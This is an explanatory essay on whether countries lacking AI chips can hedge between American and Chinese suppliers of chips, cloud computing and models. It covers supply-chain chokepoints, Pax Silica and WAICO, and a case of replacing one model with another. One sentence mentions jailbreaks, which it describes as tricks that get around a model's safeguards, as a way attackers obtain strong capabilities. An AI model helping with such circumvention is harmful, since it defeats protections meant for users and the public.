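# Can countries without their own AI chips hedge between the United States and China?

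## What hedging means, and what a country without AI chips depends on

Artificial intelligence runs on AI chips, processors built for training and running large models. American firms design most of them, and a single Taiwanese firm manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones. US export controls shut China out from the best foreign chips, and it is developing weaker ones of its own. Almost every other country buys chips, cloud services (computing time rented over the internet) or access to finished AI models from abroad, and the sellers are nearly all American or Chinese. The two governments are rivals, and both use access to AI to gain influence, so a buyer has to decide whether to commit to one side or to deal with both and keep each as insurance against losing the other. International relations scholars call the second option hedging.

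### What counts as a hedge

The term "hedging" spread from the late 1990s, when Southeast Asian governments were working out how to live beside a rising China. In the older vocabulary, a weak state could either balance, by rejecting the stronger power and building up arms or allies against it, or bandwagon, by accepting that power's lead. Kuik (2025), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, reports a growing consensus that neither word fits what the states between Washington and Beijing mostly do.

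Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a political scientist at the National University of Malaysia, describes hedging as a set of deliberately contradictory policies. Some maximise returns by taking the trade and investment that a great power offers. Others prepare the state in case the relationship turns bad. In Kuik's account, the two are meant to offset each other so that the state is not fully exposed whichever way events go. In *Theorizing Hedging*, Kuik (2026) calls this the usual conduct of lesser powers under uncertainty and compares it with what farmers and commodity traders do.

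Neutrality differs from hedging. A neutral state declines to take sides, but it may have made no provision for trouble with either power. A government can also profess neutrality while hedging. Malaysia has avoided alliances and insisted on equal distance from the powers for half a century, but Kuik (2024) points out that it has also built many practical partnerships in particular fields.

This idea of hedging is so broad that it covers nearly every state. In *Reassessing hedging*, Lim and Cooper object that a state which trades with both powers and gives up nothing has made no hard choice, and so is not hedging. They define hedging as sending signals that leave it unclear how far a state shares a great power's security interests. They argue that a state which does this gains autonomy but gives up a firmer alignment, and that such hedging is much rarer than the literature suggests. The definition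 is still disputed. Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found that scholars use the word in conflicting ways and agree on little except that it has to do with risk.

For computing power, hedging here means giving up some benefits to keep workable relations with two rival powers, so that losing one does not leave the country without supply or protection. Lim and Cooper are right that hedging involves a trade-off, but they define it by ambiguity about a country's loyalties, which does not keep a data centre running. Alignment means committing to one power's technology and rules in return for access. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a looser definition of hedging, in which a country draws on AI capabilities from several countries. By that definition, a ministry that subscribes to an American chatbot and downloads a Chinese model is already hedging,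 even though it might be helpless if the American supplier left.

A stricter test is whether the second supplier could replace enough of the first in time. Let N be the computing power the country cannot do without, K the part of its present supply that would keep working after the first supplier left, and R the amount the second supplier could deliver before the damage became serious. The hedge works only if K + R is at least N. Suppose a country uses 100 units, needs 70, and would keep 40. A second supplier that can deliver 30 units within six months is enough, provided the country can manage on 40 until then. A supplier that can deliver only 10 units, or that needs three years to deliver 30, is not enough, even if the two governments have signed cooperation agreements.

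Kuik argues in The Asan Forum's *Hedging in Post-Pandemic Asia* that small states have room to hedge as long as the United States and China stop short of open war. That may be true of diplomacy, but a supplier of computing power can end a contract in peacetime. How much this harms the country depends on what it was buying.

### The layers of dependence

Whoever controls a hub that others must pass through can shut them out of it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this the chokepoint effect, and *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies it to the AI supply chain. That chain has several hubs, and losing access to some would do harm much sooner than losing access to others.

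The AI chip supply chain begins with chip-making equipment. One Dutch company, ASML, has an effective monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and Japanese firms supply other critical tools. A country without advanced chip factories has no use for these machines, so it cannot hedge by stockpiling them or switching suppliers. Export controls on the equipment still affect such a country indirectly, because they limit how many good chips China can make and therefore how many it could sell to other countries.

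The next dependency is chips. According to Ereli, the American designer Nvidia had about 88 percent of the market for AI graphics processors in 2024, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise traces almost all AI computing power to a single foundry in Taiwan. The main Chinese alternative, Huawei's Ascend line, is small. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

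Chips can sit in the buyer's own building and keep working after the seller stops selling. They belong to K. But a fixed stock of chips soon becomes small relative to the market. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, or grows roughly 2.5 times a year. At that pace, a cluster equal to 1 percent of one quarter's world sales equals 0.4 percent of a quarter's sales a year later and 0.16 percent after two years. Owning chips may also become less private. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, assesses methods for verifying where a chip is located, which regulators want in order to fight smuggling. Knowing a chip's location would not in itself let a supplier turn it off, but it would help the supplier decide whether to send the next batch.

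A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. No foreign government can withdraw the building, and the host country can regulate and tax it. *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty" in public clouds by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes between the amount of AI computing on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chip vendors. A country can have plenty of computing on its territory and still depend on foreign companies to own the data centres and supply the chips. For example, Chatham House notes that the United Arab Emirates' giant Stargate data centre depends on partnerships with the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI.

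The cloud operator runs the machines and rents out time on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold well over 60 percent of the world market by Ereli's figures. Customers can't stockpile computing time, and an operator can close their accounts from its head office on another continent. To switch to a rival cloud, a customer must first move its data and rework its software, and the rival needs spare capacity. All the large American vendors now sell "sovereign" versions of their services to ease these worries. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange a customer's dependence without ending it.

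The model runs on the hardware. Its developer trains it by using a large cluster of chips to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its answers are good. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training happens in big, occasional bursts, and a country can leave it entirely to others. Inference requires chips every time anyone uses the model, so even a country that has never trained one needs more computing power as its offices and factories come to rely on AI.

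A model's developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, as the leading American companies mostly do, and it can end that access at once. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download this open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Chatham House judges that middle powers are much better off relying on foreign open models than on closed ones, but warns that they are still dependent. A downloaded model does not improve on its own, so a country that wants a better one must go back to the same few developers. The country also needs chips to run any model it downloads.

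Applications, such as a hospital's record system or a bank's fraud checks, are the easiest layer for a country to build itself. A local firm can write an application that works with several models, then replace a closed American model with an open Chinese one at modest expense, but it still needs another model to be available. Across all these layers, a country can keep chips and open weights but they fall behind, while suppliers keep cloud services and closed models current but can revoke them overnight.

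### How the world's computing power is divided

Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Of all the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 percent has gone to the United States, about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, and about 18 percent to everyone else. The American share is rising. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026, which left 22 percent for China and the rest of the world. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful models.

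Ownership of AI computing power is as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Some of the computing power outside the United States therefore belongs to American companies. Training is even more concentrated. Using Epoch's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

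Hawkins and colleagues counted the countries that host AI chips for nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which cover about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in just 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union and 57 in the rest of the world. Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Only 24 of the 33 countries had hardware suited to training; the other nine could offer only inference. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

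In an earlier study, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divided countries into Compute North (with training hardware), Compute South (inference only) and Compute Desert (no AI computing in the public cloud). On the newer count, some 160 countries fall in the desert. The count covers only big public clouds, not private clusters or small local providers, so a few of those countries have more AI computing than it shows. If ownership also matters, and a sovereign country is one where domestic firms run the data centres on its own soil, only the United States, China and a handful of European states qualify.

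### Three kinds of country

Some countries without frontier AI chips of their own are less exposed than others because they have things that the chip makers need.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea each hold a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. The Dutch chokepoint is ASML. Japan and the Netherlands are China's main foreign sources of critical chip-making machines, according to the Nikkei Asia analysis in *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*. South Korean firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Epoch AI forecasts that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

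However, a leading company does not necessarily give its home country a matching degree of power. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records separately where firms have their headquarters and where production takes place. Companies based in Switzerland occupy nine positions in the chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Liu and Turobov caution that neither headquarters nor production gives a government control by itself.

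The Gulf states and Kazakhstan belong to a second group, which can offer energy, capital or minerals. The Gulf states have cheap power and plenty of capital. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and this year it signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for what it calls a data center valley. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers their best leverage, since a shortage could hold back even the United States by 2030.

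Lokshin (2026), in the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, is much less optimistic about this. He uses a trade model of 85 countries to examine which of them could profitably sell computing to others. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has one world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 percent. Modest worries about regulation, finance or political trust are enough to cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. The two views are partly compatible, because a country that is a poor exporter of computing may still be a useful host when American companies run short of power at home. But Lokshin includes geopolitical alignment among the things buyers want, and a hedging country can offer less of it.

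Most countries have neither a chokepoint nor much to trade. Ereli includes in this group much of sub-Saharan Africa and large parts of South and Southeast Asia, Central Asia and Latin America, where unreliable electricity and scarce capital are the first obstacles. In many low-income countries about 5 percent of people use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones, so a cut-off today would do them little harm. Some countries are harder to classify. Vietnam has few AI supply-chain firms of its own, but it hosts four positions in Liu and Turobov's scheme, including chip assembly and testing for foreign companies.

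### Pax Silica and WAICO

Both powers have begun to organise their partners. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The European Commission signed for the EU in June 2026, and by August the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories. A separate AI Opportunity Statement, about wider access to AI, had 35.

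Members can expect investment, manufacturing work and a place in American-led supply chains. In November, ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as all seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The sums involved are modest. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how they will be financed.

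China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, its permanent seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body for cooperation and global governance. Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the 37 members, which include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brazil and South Africa. Brazil and South Africa are each the only country on their continent that hosts public-cloud AI computing.

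WAICO offers training, joint research, a platform to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN's work on AI. Its members also get a voice in setting standards. None of this is a promise of chips, so membership by itself adds nothing to R. Pax Silica's declaration is a framework for coordination and does not guarantee chips either, but the US government, which leads Pax Silica, decides who may buy Nvidia's chips.

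Kazakhstan has joined both. The US State Department, quoted in Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), says a trusted partner in Pax Silica cannot also engage substantively in initiatives that advance a competing vision of AI. A draft US letter on exclusivity suggests the same position.

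## The view that dependence on frontier compute forces a choice

The State Department can tell its partners in Pax Silica to keep away from Chinese AI projects, but a country will comply only if refusing would cost it more. Some analysts think AI will soon put most countries in that position. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done much to develop the argument since 2025, sometimes with his colleague Sam Winter-Levy. The version below is stronger than anything they have published, because it leaves out their doubts:

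1. To stay competitive and safe, a country will need the best AI available, and adequate AI will not do.
2. The best AI requires frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips that train the top models and can run them for a whole economy.
3. The United States controls most of that compute.
4. Washington can withdraw access, and a buyer cannot stockpile AI services in advance.
5. Washington can make continued access conditional on giving up Chinese technology.
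6. So a country has to choose, and will usually have to choose Washington.

The best supported of these claims is that the United States leads China in compute, by about seven to one on Epoch AI's figures. With a gap that large, a buyer that lost access to American compute probably couldn't turn to China instead, as it could if the two countries had equal shares.

Washington has also shown that it can withdraw access. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, a US export-control directive in June 2026 led the American developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the controls ended. A country would normally respond to an unreliable supplier by finding a second one, but under the exclusivity condition it can lose the first by doing so.

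Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that condition. Let p be the chance that Washington cuts off an aligned country, q the chance that it cuts off a country that also deals with China, and s the share of the damage that a Chinese supplier could offset. If a full cut-off does damage of 1, the aligned country's expected loss is p and the hedging country's is q(1 − s). Hedging therefore gives the smaller expected loss when s is greater than 1 − p/q, leaving aside any other drawbacks of hedging.

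Suppose p is 5 percent. If Washington doesn't mind Chinese ties, q is also 5 percent and any second supplier helps. If those ties raise q to 20 percent, a second supplier helps only if it offsets more than 75 percent of the damage. If Washington strictly enforces exclusivity, q is 100 percent and the second supplier must offset more than 95 percent.

The argument also depends on the claim that countries need the best AI. If less capable AI is good enough, s is large, because a country can get by on downloaded Chinese models and the chips it already owns. That need is the argument's weakest premise, since it is a forecast about how whole economies will compete. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, concede that the success of any strategy depends above all on how much better frontier AI is than the second best.

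People can already do useful work without frontier compute. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, a Chinese open-weight model that researchers in Montreal trained further on 20 African languages. Such models can run on far less hardware than a giant data centre. But Leicht's worry is about countries whose rivals have better AI.

### Trade dependence and network hubs

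The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a seller can turn a customer's dependence into political influence because it has the power to interrupt trade. The smaller partner usually has more to fear, because the same trade is a larger part of its economy. Trade worth $10 billion a year is 10 percent of a $100 billion economy but 0.05 percent of a $20 trillion one. The threat is also stronger when the smaller country would struggle to find another partner.

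The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports their finding that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. This complicates the advice to choose Washington, because a country that gives up Chinese technology to protect its supply of American chips may expose itself to Chinese pressure over the rest of its trade.

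AI differs from most trade because so much of it passes through a few companies. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such hubs form and how governments use them. Businesses adopt a shared service because it is efficient, and each new user makes it more attractive to the next. For example, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks by then had little choice but to use it, although nobody had designed it as a weapon.

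A government with authority over a hub can shut others out of it and can also watch what they do there, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Both uses require jurisdiction over the hub and laws that let the government order them. The United States, with its allies' help, could do both in bank messaging. On the internet it could collect enormous amounts of information, but it had no legal power to order American companies to cut other countries off. Export controls provide that power for AI chips, and the June directive extended it to finished models.

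Farrell and Newman also describe limits to this power. The oil market has many sellers and no single point of control, and countries may leave a network once the harm of staying outweighs the benefit. After the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains, Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. *The Weaponized World Economy* says that by 2025 other powers had chokepoints of their own. Most countries without their own AI chips have no such chokepoint and no prospect of building a replacement for Nvidia.

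### Why adequate AI might not be enough

In *Import Imperatives*, a February 2026 post, Leicht gives three reasons why a middle power should want the best AI. The first is commercial. He expects AI to speed up competition and shrink margins until firms with slightly weaker systems lose to firms with slightly better ones. His examples are high-frequency trading, where firms spend fortunes to save microseconds, and AI development itself.

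The second reason is that a government with weaker AI systems may be unable to keep up once companies and citizens use AI to write regulatory filings, lawsuits and complaints. The third is that criminals and hostile states will use AI to find weaknesses in a country's computer systems, and defenders with worse tools may find them too late.

The commercial argument relies on unusual markets such as high-speed trading, where a firm that is second by a microsecond may earn nothing. A hospital with the second-best diagnostic system can still treat its patients. The security argument is better, but defenders do not always need a frontier model. Leicht expects attackers to get near-leading capabilities from stolen models, jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards) and open-source systems. Against most of these attackers, a defender might also need only a near-leading model. That may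 not be enough against a hostile state with its own frontier model.

Leicht says these arguments are uncertain and claims only decent odds that some will prove right. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that a few months' lead matters little when a new product takes 24 months to leave the production line. The lead matters more if AI shortens that cycle, because whoever starts first can test a product, learn from the results and begin the next one sooner. His strongest case for needing the frontier therefore depends on an economy that moves much faster than today's.

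### Three worlds, only one with room to balance

Even a country that needs the best AI could deal with both powers if the seller didn't object. Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) considers when that might be possible, describing three scenarios that differ in what Washington and Beijing want from AI.

In a securitized world, the United States and China treat AI mainly as a matter of national security and share their best chips and models only with trusted partners. A middle power has to pick one of them as its patron and make itself hard to replace in that patron's supply chain or alliances. It must also prove that it can guard data centres, enforce export controls and prevent leaks, which will be hard if it has close ties to the other side.

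In a mercantilist world, AI is more like oil. The great powers want revenue and market share, so they sell to whoever can pay. A middle power can bargain with both sides if it has a source of income, such as manufacturing, natural resources or a place in the AI supply chain. India has done something similar by keeping workable relations with China while tying its economy closely to the United States. This is the only one of the three worlds that leaves room to balance, because each seller cares more about making the sale than about who else the customer buys from.

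In the third scenario, American and Chinese doctrines clash. The United States restricts its best AI to protect its lead, while China, unable to catch up, spreads cheap, open models to win customers and allies. Middle powers must then choose between expensive alignment with Washington and cheaper alignment with Beijing. A country that chooses Beijing may regret it if the restricted American systems turn out to be essential.

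A country in this third world could plausibly use both American and Chinese AI. It could buy American access for its banks and download a Chinese model for its schools, and Beijing would have little reason to object. The country would have to choose only if Washington demanded it. Leicht discussed exclusive deals, in which a great power trades AI access for resources or manufacturing capacity and shuts out its rival. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he also suggested that foreign firms will have to pass American security standards to get the most restricted models, and he thinks those standards will inevitably cover ties to China. A country could then face an exclusivity condition one firm at a time, without any government announcing it.

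Leicht's analysis was based on the technology of mid-2025. He put the best open models about half a year behind the frontier, expected chips to stay scarce through 2026 with Nvidia unchallenged at the top, and thought China was too far behind to restrict its own exports. The shortage was still severe in May 2026. Leicht's *Cut Off* reports that Anthropic was then looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. Leicht now estimates that fast followers, the developers that copy frontier methods soon after they appear, are six to nine months behind.

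The biggest change is in who may use the best models. In 2025 almost anyone could pay for access. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, only to a limited group of US-based companies, and OpenAI then restricted a similar model. On 24 April, ORF Middle East notes, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 models with open weights. This split between restricted American models and open Chinese ones resembles the world of clashing doctrines, although companies, not the government, imposed the first American restrictions.

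China's openness may not last either. Tunguz reports in *The Great Segmentation* that in August the Chinese developer Z.ai put its flagship open-weight model behind a review linked to $10 billion in revenue at the company hosting it. This condition comes from one firm's licence rather than a state export regime, but it weakens the assumption that Chinese models will always come without conditions.

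Winter-Levy and Leicht use similar reasoning to compare three strategies. Countries that bandwagon, as Britain appears to be doing, get access by staying close to a great power, but become more dependent on its goodwill. Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia come closest to hedging, which offers cheap and stable access while markets stay open and systems work together, but could fail if the world splits into blocs. France and a few others say they want sovereignty, but lack the energy, computing power and talent to reach the frontier.

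In December 2025 the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain over food safety standards, which suggests that alignment with Washington does not guarantee technology cooperation. Winter-Levy and Leicht therefore advise middle powers not to lock themselves into any single path, which is much more cautious than saying they must choose. But they rule out any path that would make a country lose access to imported frontier AI. If that access required strict exclusivity, hedging would be ruled out too.

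### Overcharging, throttling and cut-off

The dangers of relying on a foreign supplier range from high prices to complete loss of service, and a second supplier helps with some more than others. Leicht distinguishes three of these dangers in *Import Imperatives*.

The mildest is overcharging, where prices rise or next year's contract no longer includes the strongest version of the model. His remedy is competition, which he says a country can preserve by avoiding data centre deals that tie it to one developer's models and by building its applications so that it can replace the underlying model.

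Throttling is more serious. A supplier short of computing power may keep it for training or for customers at home, or may hold back supply to raise prices, as oil exporters do. It can always blame a shortage, so a contract gives limited protection. Leicht recommends buying from providers with data centres in different places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the customer's own territory. Enough domestic computing power would be safer, but it is expensive.

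The worst case is a complete cut-off, which Leicht compares with Russia's use of energy exports. He thinks no country can avoid the risk entirely, because an economy run permanently on wartime infrastructure would go broke in peacetime. He suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a developer somewhat behind the frontier in a friendly country as a fallback. For Europeans, that could be the French company Mistral.

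A country can deal with overcharging, and with much of the risk of throttling, without using Chinese suppliers. It can do this by making Amazon compete with Microsoft, or Anthropic with OpenAI. But an order from Washington would bind all of these companies at once, including their data centres in Norway and the Gulf. Only a cut-off by the US government calls for a supplier outside American control, and a Chinese supplier would be most useful in that case, if it had enough capacity.

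Leicht prefers American suppliers and says he would even if China could mount a competitive export programme, but he accepts that "playing both sides" will serve some middle powers well. He does not think siding with one power is safe either. He told 80,000 Hours that every strategy short of building a frontier model is a hedge or a bet on how AI develops, and that building one would be an enormous project even for a coalition.

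### Whether a supplier would drive away its own customers

One objection is that a supplier that cuts off its customers destroys its own market. Leicht takes this seriously, calling a cut-off a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time.

Leicht gives a partial reply in *Cut Off*. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so when a software company loses a customer, its profit falls by nearly the full amount that customer paid. An AI company, however, needs scarce chips to answer each request. Suppose it can supply 100 units of computing and its customers want 130. If it drops a country that buys 10, demand falls to 120 and it still sells all 100. If customers had wanted only 90, it would lose the sale. He concludes that the shortage has "strongly diminished" buyers' market power but not removed it.

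This reply works only while computing power is scarce, and Leicht wants countries to build many more data centres. It also leaves out the effect on other customers. If Washington cut off one country without a good reason, others would look for alternatives, as China did after the ZTE affair. But that would help them only if alternatives existed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht argued that withholding chips from Europe is less risky for Washington than withholding them from China, because in five years Europe would have no chips at all rather than chips of its own. Most of the countries that might want to hedge are in a weaker position than Europe.

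Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that a cut-off today would do limited damage, because few hospitals, power grids or military systems need frontier AI to function. They expect that to change as countries build AI into essential services. A government that waits until then to look for a second supplier may be much more vulnerable to a cut-off without having any more suppliers to choose from than it has now.

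## The view that countries can still use both suppliers

Advocates of hedging propose that a country choose a supplier for each layer of AI separately, rather than look for one Chinese replacement for everything it buys from the United States. It could run Chinese open-weight models on American chips in its data centres and write its own applications. They say it can also set different requirements depending on the risk of each use. A defence ministry might use only systems that it can inspect and run itself, while a tourist office might choose on price.

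Some countries already use both suppliers. Saudi Arabia's AI company Humain launched a platform in September that uses a Chinese developer's open model, and the country also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips, according to *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026). Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said her country should be able to be "part of both" and "choose the best system".

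### Chatham House's four pathways

In a February 2026 paper (updated in March), Chatham House describes hedging as one of four options for a middle power. A country can specialize, making itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML. It can align, as the United Arab Emirates did when it gave up hopes of full independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI. It can share, pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other middle powers, as the EU does. Or it can hedge by combining technology from several foreign providers and building its own where independence matters most.

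The first three options have drawbacks that make hedging look better. A foreign buyer can acquire a specialist firm, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014. An aligned country loses access to the rival bloc's technology and has little recourse if its patron's priorities change. EU members pool a good deal of sovereignty and still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud providers.

But hedging demands a lot of a government's purchasing office. Chatham House says contracts must require systems from different suppliers to work together and penalise lock-in (arrangements that make a supplier hard to leave). The country needs engineers who can connect an American cloud to Chinese hardware and domestic models. It must also keep watching for lock-in, which can build up through data formats and interfaces without anybody deciding on it. Chatham House also advises governments to set money aside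 and negotiate with replacement suppliers in advance. This may be its most useful recommendation, since it would help a second supplier deliver in time.

Running several suppliers' systems costs more than running one, and it may arouse suspicion in Washington, Beijing and Brussels at once. Chatham House therefore recommends hedging to countries with deep technical expertise, enough money to coordinate it all, and no immediate threat to their existence, and it names Singapore and Japan.

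Japan is an odd example of hedging between the United States and China, because none of the suppliers Chatham House describes is Chinese. By its account, Japan gets chips from Nvidia, computing and frontier models from American companies, telecoms infrastructure from domestic firms such as SoftBank, and Japanese-language models for government services from its own investment. This mix fits Chatham House's loose definition of hedging, and the domestic part gives Japan some protection if an American company raises prices or fails. But if Washington ordered Nvidia and the American cloud companies to stop serving Japan, the Japanese models would need chips from somewhere else.

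Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies, told Chan and Tang that Japan will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". This approach is closer to a real hedge, but it covers the uses Japan could most easily do without.

Singapore is a better example. It belongs to Pax Silica and says it is considering joining WAICO too. Its publicly funded SEA-LION project adapts open models to Southeast Asian languages. Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, reports that SEA-LION has versions built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss model. Singapore thus added a Chinese foundation and kept the American ones, although TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presented the newest version as a change of sides.

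### Southeast Asia and the swing countries

Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) argue in *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* that the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations can draw on both ecosystems "to a surprising degree" and should resist American calls for allegiance. Their reasons include the June directive on Anthropic's models and the much lower price of Chinese models. Chinese firms also lead in using AI in factories and logistics, which matter a great deal to these economies.

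Supporters of this view also think Southeast Asia has things both powers want. Malaysia does 13 percent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging. Its former trade minister said neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. Indonesia offers land and electricity. A 360-megawatt campus in Batam, with an Australian operator and a Singapore-based co-developer, is due to start running 170,000 Nvidia accelerators in early 2027.

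The American side of this hedge is better established than the Chinese side. The Batam campus has a size and a start date, whereas the evidence for Chinese chips is a minister's statement of policy. On this account, China mostly supplies the region with models and help in applying them.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge the region's limits and say that hedging matters far less for Cambodia and Laos than building basic capacity. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces 5,000 engineering graduates a year, some of whom will leave. Electricity is also a constraint. Coal and gas supply about 70 percent of the power in the region's six largest data centre markets, and Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026. A second foreign supplier does not help with a shortage of engineers or electricity.

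Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, warns in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition* that the United States could push Southeast Asian countries towards Chinese technology by pressing them too hard to avoid it. He advises governments to tell both powers that capricious decisions will discourage long-term investment in their technology. A threat to switch suppliers is believable for models, which a country can replace fairly quickly, but less so for chips unless China has enough to export.

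Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told Chan and Tang that Beijing has to court third countries because it is trying to build a coalition, while Washington already has a strong network of allies. He said this gives power to what he calls "swing countries". Beijing's courtship includes grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to the research lab AidData.

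This view treats the United States and China as bidders in an auction. Suppose a country's cooperation is worth 10 to Washington and 6 to Beijing. Washington has to offer slightly more than 6 if Beijing is also bidding, but almost nothing if Beijing drops out. The country therefore gains from China's interest even if it ends up with American technology.

Chan's reasoning also implies that the swing countries' leverage is limited. Beijing needs them more than Washington does, so they have more leverage over China than over the United States, but China has fewer chips to offer. They also lose some leverage once they commit, because a government that has spent billions on a campus full of Nvidia hardware can't easily threaten to switch suppliers.

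### Moving one application

The layered strategy assumes that a country can change models when it needs to. Suppose a ministry uses a closed American model to read the relevant regulations and answer citizens' questions about permits. The ministry wants to be able to replace that model with a Chinese open-weight one.

The American software company Verint made a very similar move for ordinary commercial reasons. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. The team tested other models on public questions and 51 of its own, and chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the main replacement.

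At first, Qwen did not reliably format its answers in the fixed structure that the service needs so that other software can read them. Adding examples of correct output to the prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each question, quickly solved this. The rest of the old prompt worked surprisingly well. Qwen's estimated rate of correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's on Verint's own questions and 6 points higher on a public set. Qwen was also cheaper. It couldn't process files, so Verint chose an Amazon model for that.

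The ministry could follow the same steps by downloading the weights, putting them on a server, pointing the application at the new address, and comparing the new answers with the old ones. Qwen3-32B's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on a single high-end Nvidia chip. The comparison needs care, because an average can hide failures. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each prompt 50 times on successive OpenAI models. In one upgrade, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but the newer model did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts (8.3 percent). For a ministry, the prompts that get worse might include questions about the rules on disability benefits.

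Verint was replacing an old, small model, which made improvement easier. A ministry that used the latest American model for difficult legal work might not find a replacement as good.

### What is easy to move and what is not

Ordinary documents and databases can stay as they are when a country switches suppliers. Interfaces are also fairly easy to switch, because many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. Prompts are less predictable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 percent on average, a small loss, but enough to show that the tuning did not carry over.

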